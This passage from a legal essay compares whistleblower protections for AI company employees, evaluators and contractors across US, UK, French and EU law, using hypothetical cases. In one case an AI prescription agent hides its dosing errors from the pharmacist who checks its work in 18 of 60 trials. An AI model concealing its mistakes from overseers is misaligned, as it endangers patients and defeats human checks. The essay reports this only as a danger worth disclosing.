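The other main objection is that judges can't tell which expert is right about a technical danger. This objection also applies to the EU's rules on going public. A company might also have to reveal more secrets to prove that the leak did harm. The Law Commission had a similar worry about official secrets, which is partly why it wanted to stop requiring prosecutors to prove damage in cases against officials.

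Courts already decide technical disputes about medicines and patents with the help of experts, and they can hear sensitive evidence in private. Judges are also used to assessing people's conduct, so they can sometimes decide whether to excuse a leak without deciding how dangerous the model is. They can ask whether the leaker had good grounds for her fears, consulted anyone who understood the risk, and removed details that an attacker could use.

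The Canadian and Tshwane approach to mistakes seems better than the Law Commission's, under which a careful and reasonable leaker could still lose because the disclosure turned out not to serve the public. In AI, where even specialists disagree about what a test result means, that would punish people for failing to predict which expert a judge would believe. A leaker should still have to answer for harm she could reasonably have foreseen.

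### A missing test in Paris

Suppose an AI company in Paris tests an agent that handles hospital prescriptions. In 18 of 60 trials (30%), the agent gets a dose wrong and hides the mistake from the pharmacist who checks its work. The company leaves the test out of its safety report and starts selling the agent. Assume no law required it to publish the result. A tester warns her manager and then the company's hotline, and hears nothing for two months. She gives a reporter the 12-page test report, after removing her colleagues' names. The company fires her, and prosecutors charge her with theft.

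The tester's two internal warnings would help her on the question of channels, but she didn't try a regulator. Halet was able to skip the official routes because his employer's whole business depended on the practice he objected to. A health regulator might well have acted on the tester's report, so her failure to try one is the weakest part of her case. She could answer that hospitals were already using the agent and that patients could die while she waited. The EU Whistleblower Directive has its own conditions for going to the press, but failing to meet one of them would not automatically decide her claim under the Convention.

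The test report is authentic, although the company may say a software bug caused the result. If the employee who leaked it had rerun the trials or asked a colleague to check them, she should keep her protection even if the company turned out to be right. If she had only heard about the test over lunch, she would probably lose it. To assess her good faith, the judges would look for a payment, a grudge or a job offer from a rival. A recent fight over a promotion would hurt her case, even if it had nothing to do with the leak.

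The public interest is very strong because patients could be hurt by a risk that neither they nor their doctors know about. A court should give little weight to the company's claim of harm from sales it lost because hospitals learned the truth, and more weight to harm to other people. If a hospital had supplied real patient records for the test and she had left the names in, she would have harmed the patients she was trying to protect.

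She would probably win on these facts. Even a small fine would then be disproportionate, because she has already lost her job. Article 5 should also defeat a trade-secret claim by the company, since hiding a dangerous test from hospitals is wrongdoing whether or not it is illegal.

A court would be much less likely to excuse her if she had copied the company's whole testing server, including working instructions for attacks on hospital networks. The public would learn little more about the prescription agent, and the possible harm would be far greater. The court might split its verdict, as Luxembourg's courts did with Deltour, excusing her for the 12 pages but convicting her over the rest.

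If she worked in San Francisco, the newspaper could probably still publish the 12 pages, but she couldn't rely on Article 5 or the six criteria. Even in Paris, winning might take her years. Halet handed over the last of his documents in December 2012 and won his case in February 2023.

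## Which routes are open to people inside AI companies

An insider who has to decide this week can't count on a judge excusing her ten years from now. Suppose a large private AI company in San Francisco plans to release a model in two weeks. In a safety test, the model broke into a simulated hospital network without human help in 9 of 40 attempts. The company's published safety framework promises not to sell such a model without adequate safeguards. The company has added a filter it considers adequate. Six people who know about the test think that a competent attacker could get around it and that one real attack might kill about 30 people.

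All six people have the same evidence, but their rights depend on where they work and for whom. The answers are current as of December 5, 2026, and the law is still changing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, notes that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Small differences in the facts can also reverse an answer, so anyone in one of these positions needs a lawyer's advice on their own case before acting.

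### A safety researcher in San Francisco

An employee who believes a release would break her company's safety framework is best protected if she tells the California attorney general or a manager with authority to investigate. SB 53 makes the framework binding, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe the company is violating it, even if she turns out to be wrong.

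Section 1102.5 also applies even when finding such problems is part of the employee's job. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that in some other states, a company can argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was only doing her work and so was not a whistleblower.

The attorney general may have no other way to learn about the test. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but in most of the incidents it lists, a model or stolen model weights have already hurt somebody, so a failed test on a simulated network probably doesn't qualify.

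Talking to an outside evaluator is much riskier, even for an employee who works with evaluators every day. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). If an employee goes to a newspaper, American whistleblower laws are unlikely to protect her job.

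If the framework were too vague for the release to violate it, her only ground for a report under SB 53 would be the danger itself, and 30 expected deaths fall below the law's threshold. She might then have to rely on a federal law unrelated to AI.

### If the company has a federal contract

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects employees of companies that hold federal contracts, subcontracts or grants. A parallel law, section 4701 of Title 10, covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. These laws could apply to much of the AI industry. In mid-2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

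According to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, section 4712 allows an employee to report a violation of law related to a federal contract, gross mismanagement of one, gross waste of federal money, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The report can go to an inspector general (an official who investigates waste and misconduct at a federal agency), a member of Congress, a law enforcement agency, a court, or the federal staff who oversee the contract. It can also go to someone at the company who is responsible for dealing with misconduct, such as a compliance officer, but the researcher's own manager might not qualify.

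The item about danger could help her a great deal, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. The company would reply that a commercial release is unrelated to its government work, and the same official summary describes the law as covering disclosures "about a Federal grant or contract." But the item about danger, unlike the other four on the list, doesn't mention a contract, a grant or federal funds, so she seems to have the better reading. She might be the first AI employee to test it.

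An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and cover her legal costs. If the agency denies her relief or takes no action within 210 days of the complaint, she can sue in federal court. The inspector general can extend the investigation by up to 180 days if the employee agrees, so she might wait 390 days before she can sue. PolicyRisk, which publishes a copy of the Code, notes that no contract can waive these rights and that agencies must make sure contractors tell their workers about them.

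### An engineer on a work visa

An engineer on the same team writes training software. He is on an H-1B visa, which depends on his employer's sponsorship, and nearly all his wealth is in company shares that he can't yet sell. On paper his rights are almost the same as the researcher's. Section 1102.5 protects him if he reports a breach of the framework to the attorney general, and the contractor law covers him too. SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic danger probably doesn't cover him, because assessing risk isn't his job.

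His immigration status may lapse before he can enforce those rights. If the company fires him, he usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change his status or leave the country, and an inspector general may still be reviewing his complaint when that period ends. California allows him to ask a court for an early order restoring his job while the case continues. For him, this is the most valuable remedy in the law, provided he gets it within the 60 days.

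The shares are a separate worry. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not "wages." They expect an employee could probably recover vested shares, but the law on unvested shares is unsettled. The company also decides who can take part in its next share sale.

An anonymous report to the attorney general is risky if only a dozen people saw the test. Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit, because the employee would have to show that the company knew or suspected he had made the report. The route Jacob Coxon took, resigning and then speaking out, is practically closed to him because his 60 days would start when his job ended.

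### An outside evaluator

The evaluator who ran the 40 attempts works for a nonprofit testing group that has access to the model under a written agreement. She probably understands the result better than anyone, and she has the least protection of the five people doing unclassified work. American whistleblower laws mostly protect employees from retaliation by their own employer. The AI company doesn't employ her, so it can end the agreement, refuse her group access to the next model, or sue for breach of confidentiality.

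She has one useful protection in the United States, the federal trade-secret immunity, which applies to any individual. It lets her confidentially give the results to the attorney general to report a suspected violation of SB 53. The company could still sue her or her group for breach of contract, though a court might refuse to enforce a clause that hid lawbreaking from the authorities.

The EU's AI Office may be more receptive to her. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promised not to retaliate against "any person" who tells the authorities about systemic risks after learning of them through work for the company. As Kodama and Chen quote it, the wording seems to include evaluators, but she would have no obvious way to sue if the company broke its promise. The code also recommends giving evaluators at least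 20 business days with a model before its release. If she had only five, she could report that to the AI Office along with her opinion of the filter.

An outside evaluator can raise a safety problem with the company first, but her whole testing group could lose its access. Going to a newspaper is effectively ruled out, because she would be breaking her confidentiality agreement and no law would excuse her. Koch recounts that in September, Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. That would let her see more of what goes wrong, but it would not give her an employee's legal rights.

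### Colleagues in London and Paris

British law protects a researcher in the London office if she reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety is in danger. She doesn't need to show that the company broke its framework. She can safely tell her manager, but finding the right official is harder because Britain has no general AI regulator, so she would need a listed body whose remit covers the problem.

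She could also talk to a reporter. This is risky because a tribunal would decide afterwards whether she had acted reasonably. But it is a real option if her manager has ignored her and she leaves out how the attack works.

If the company dismisses her, she has seven days to ask an employment tribunal for interim relief. A tribunal that thinks she is likely to win can order the company to keep paying her until the full hearing. The engineer in San Francisco would benefit even more from such a quick remedy.

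French whistleblower law protects reports of crimes, breaches of national or EU law, and threats to the general interest, so an employee in Paris doesn't have to identify a breach of EU law. A danger to hospitals should qualify as a threat to the general interest. The inadequate filter probably also breaches EU law, since the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. French law protects the employee from retaliation if he reports the problem to the company or a French authority, or the EU breach to the AI Office.

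The AI Office aims to respond within three months, but the model comes out in two weeks, so if he warns the public before the release, he can't argue that officials failed to act. He would have to show an imminent or manifest danger, or good reason to think the authorities would not help. Simply preferring a newspaper to an official would not be enough. A model that can attack hospitals makes a decent case for imminent or manifest danger, but he would be taking a risk.

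### A cleared employee on a classified project

The sixth person works for the same company and holds a security clearance. She is testing a version of the model for a government customer, and her results are classified. If the customer is an ordinary Pentagon office, the defense contractor law protects her reports, as long as she gives classified details only to people authorized to receive them.

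If the customer is an intelligence agency such as the NSA, neither contractor law covers an AI company's employee. Congress gave intelligence contractors a separate protection in early 2018 (DeVine 2019, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*). It lets employees report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, the head of the agency or the intelligence committees of Congress.

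A 1998 law sets out how a classified complaint reaches the congressional intelligence committees. A whistleblower takes an "urgent concern," such as a serious problem in running an intelligence activity, to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the whistleblower can contact the committees directly, but only after telling the inspector general and following the agency's instructions for handling classified information.

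In 2019, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress because Justice Department lawyers said it was not an urgent concern. Congress later gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*.

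That change helps her, but the law also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and the agency may say that a dispute over a filter is one of those. Even if everything goes smoothly, the process takes up to 21 days, so the agency could be using the model before the committees hear about it.

Her legal remedies are weak too. According to POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, inspectors general can investigate retaliation but can't force an agency to undo it. The law leaves enforcement to the president, and unlike a contractor on unclassified work, she can't take a retaliation claim to an ordinary court. She could also be imprisoned for going to the press, as Reality Winner was.

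A government that ran its own advanced AI project could offer employees a better route. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. The employee could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for her. But nobody has tested in court whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels, so Congress would need to make that protection explicit.

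### Comparing the routes

The speeds in the table are rough estimates of how long an insider might wait for a meaningful response.

| Route | Legal protection | Speed | Confidentiality | Power to act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's internal channel | Good for reports of lawbreaking, patchier for legal dangers | Hours to weeks | Depends on the company | Can stop the release | Executives may already have accepted the risk |
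| State attorney general | Strong in California for violations | Weeks to months | Good until a case reaches court | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Few technical staff |
| Federal inspector general | Good for contractors' staff | Months | Fairly good | Can investigate and recommend | Needs a federal contract or grant |
| Member of Congress | Good for contractors' staff | Days for a reply, years for a law | Depends on the office | Letters, hearings and committee subpoenas | Can't stop a release |
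| Intelligence committees | Some, but no access to a court | About three weeks | Secret from the public, but the agency knows | Oversight and budgets | The government enforces the rules against itself |
| EU AI Office | Strong if EU law governs the job | Up to three months, or six | Anonymous inbox | Inspections, orders and fines | Leaves out most American staff |
| Newspaper | None in the US, conditional in Europe | Days to weeks | Good unless the company traces the source | None, though companies often react | The source carries the risk |

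Only the company can stop a release in an afternoon. State officials can act forcefully but usually need longer. According to Lau and colleagues, Florida tried in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, but a request like that has to go through a court. Where the law protects both disclosures, it makes sense for someone with two weeks before a release to warn the company in writing and write to an official the same day. The company can then fix the problem, and the official has a dated record if it doesn't.

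### The most serious gap is legal danger

A gap matters more if it keeps people from reporting at all than if it makes reporting slower or more expensive. By that standard, the lack of protection for warnings about lawful conduct is the most serious gap. It affects nearly every American AI employee outside New York and Illinois, and it applies to the risks that legislators haven't thought of yet. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) counts 44 states where courts may protect someone fired for acting in the public interest, but those courts have required the employee to name a specific statute that the company violated.

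The proposed fix is the AWPA with the words about a company's failure to respond removed. Companies could reasonably object that nearly every major release strikes some employee as too dangerous. If each of those employees could become hard to fire by writing to the government, managers would struggle to run a safety team, and officials would spend their time on technical disagreements.

That drawback seems acceptable, because the law would protect the warning without giving the employee a veto over the release. The company could still dismiss her for poor work if it could prove that was the reason. Some reformers want to go further. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Almost any disclosure might lower the risk slightly, so this test would exclude very little.

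States could close the gap themselves, as New York did, and a general employment law might last longer than one about AI. The House draft from June included a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 is such a law, at least in part, but New York's section 740 applies to employers generally.

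### People who are not employees

Evaluators come second because there are fewer of them, although the White House Accord will soon add company-appointed auditors. Gitau and colleagues would extend the AWPA to evaluators and let them sue the AI company directly. Federal law already protects a contractor's staff even though the government doesn't employ them.

American law doesn't oblige AI companies to give evaluators access. If ending a partnership with an evaluator could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious company might never agree to a partnership, and the public would learn less than it does now. A compromise would let companies decline to renew an agreement when it expires, but forbid them to end it early or sue because an evaluator went to the authorities. Companies that sell in the EU have less freedom to refuse evaluators, since the EU's code of practice calls for independent testing of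 most new models.

### Shares and visas

Equity and immigration status come third because they can make it ruinous for people to use their rights but don't take those rights away. Gitau and colleagues want back pay to explicitly include equity, partly as a deterrent. They note that a $600,000 payout would be 0.01% of the $6 billion a company might spend on stock for its staff each year.

Shares in a private company have no public market price, so a judge would have to estimate what they would have been worth. An award to a senior researcher could reach many millions of dollars, which might tempt someone who expected to be fired anyway to file a report first. A company could protect itself by keeping good records of why and when it planned the dismissal.

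The visa proposal would let a whistleblower stay and work for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending. It invites the same suspicion, and many in Congress would resist it as an immigration measure. Ganz and Koch would grant temporary status only if there was reasonable cause to believe the reported conduct had happened. This would screen out invented claims, but somebody would have to check the facts within 60 days. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which already exist for people who help with criminal cases. Because a law enforcement agency has to request them, these visas suit an engineer who reports fraud much better than one who reports a danger that breaks no law. The United States can also grant only 200 a year to ordinary criminal informants.

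### Going to the press

Advocates disagree about whether American law should ever protect disclosures to the public, and two July 2026 documents by Abra Ganz and Karl Koch give different answers. In an analysis written with Gitau and Sayidali, they support protecting someone who goes public after other channels fail or when the danger is imminent. In their own guide, Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice includes such a rule, but advise against it because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

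Federal employees already have some legal protection when they tell the press about a danger. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to cut protection on some long flights during a hijacking alert. In 2015, the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that he lost whistleblower protection by revealing sensitive security information. Extending a similar right to employees of AI companies would be a big step, and nobody can take back a dangerous technical detail once a newspaper prints it. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting descriptions of a danger but not instructions for causing it.

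This gap ranks fourth because better official channels would make it less important. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who thought that telling a journalist anonymously might work best for an urgent concern, but who would have preferred a more structured channel if one existed.

### Officials without engineers, and slow remedies

Ganz and Koch want every office that receives AI warnings to have technical experts on staff or on call, because officials can't do much with a report they don't understand. They also want fixed deadlines for replying, because people who expect no response tend not to report. Hiring experts would be difficult because the main federal pay scale stops at about $200,000, well under half of what a typical Anthropic engineer earns. The experts an agency could afford might also hope to work for the companies later. Borrowing university specialists for particular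 cases would be cheaper, but they would need to declare any ties to the industry.

Slow remedies come last because they harm people who have already spoken, although their reputation for slowness surely deters others. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a Boeing employee who complained of retaliation. The Labor Department's investigation took nearly four years, and another three passed before lawyers questioned him under oath. He died in March 2024, while still giving evidence. The AWPA's 180-day limit would let AI employees escape such a delay.

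Gitau and colleagues cite a federal mining law as a precedent for early court orders that keep people in their jobs. A company could fairly object to giving someone it distrusts another year of access to its model weights. The order could instead require the company to keep paying the employee in full and vesting their shares, but allow it to suspend their access.

### Independent help

Kodama and Chen write that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations, and they recommend finding one through the House of Representatives' list of support organizations or AIWI's Contact Hub. One employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would break a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements generally do not prevent employees from reporting lawbreaking to the California attorney general, and a lawyer could explain this in one call.

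A lawyer can work out which facts a report needs for a statute to cover it, and can often contact an official without naming the client. But she can't promise that a judge will agree, or stop the company from firing the client in the meantime. If the employee's story includes classified information, a lawyer without a security clearance can't hear all of it, because a law license doesn't grant access to classified material.

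Third Opinion, one of two other services AIWI offers, lets insiders anonymously ask independent technical experts a question without revealing anything confidential. The San Francisco researcher could ask whether a general type of filter usually stops skilled attackers, and she might learn from the answer that she had misunderstood the problem. The experts couldn't judge the actual filter, since she couldn't share its details.

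AIWI's defense grants can help with legal costs, but they are unlikely to make up for an engineer's lost shares and can't renew a visa. A modest grant might run out quickly if the company is determined to fight, as the Shultz family's legal bills in the Theranos case suggest. AIWI also campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, whereas a lawyer's duty is to the client, even if the client would be better off saying nothing.

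Psst.org, a nonprofit that helped write the report by Wilson and colleagues, tries to connect insiders who have noticed the same problem. They can leave information in an encrypted online safe, and the nonprofit's staff look for others with matching concerns. This could have helped at Boeing, where ten more employees went public after another whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died. Each had seen hazards without knowing about the others, so none could show how widespread the problem was. An AI employee should still ask a lawyer before using such a safe, because a company may treat the deposit itself as a breach of confidentiality.
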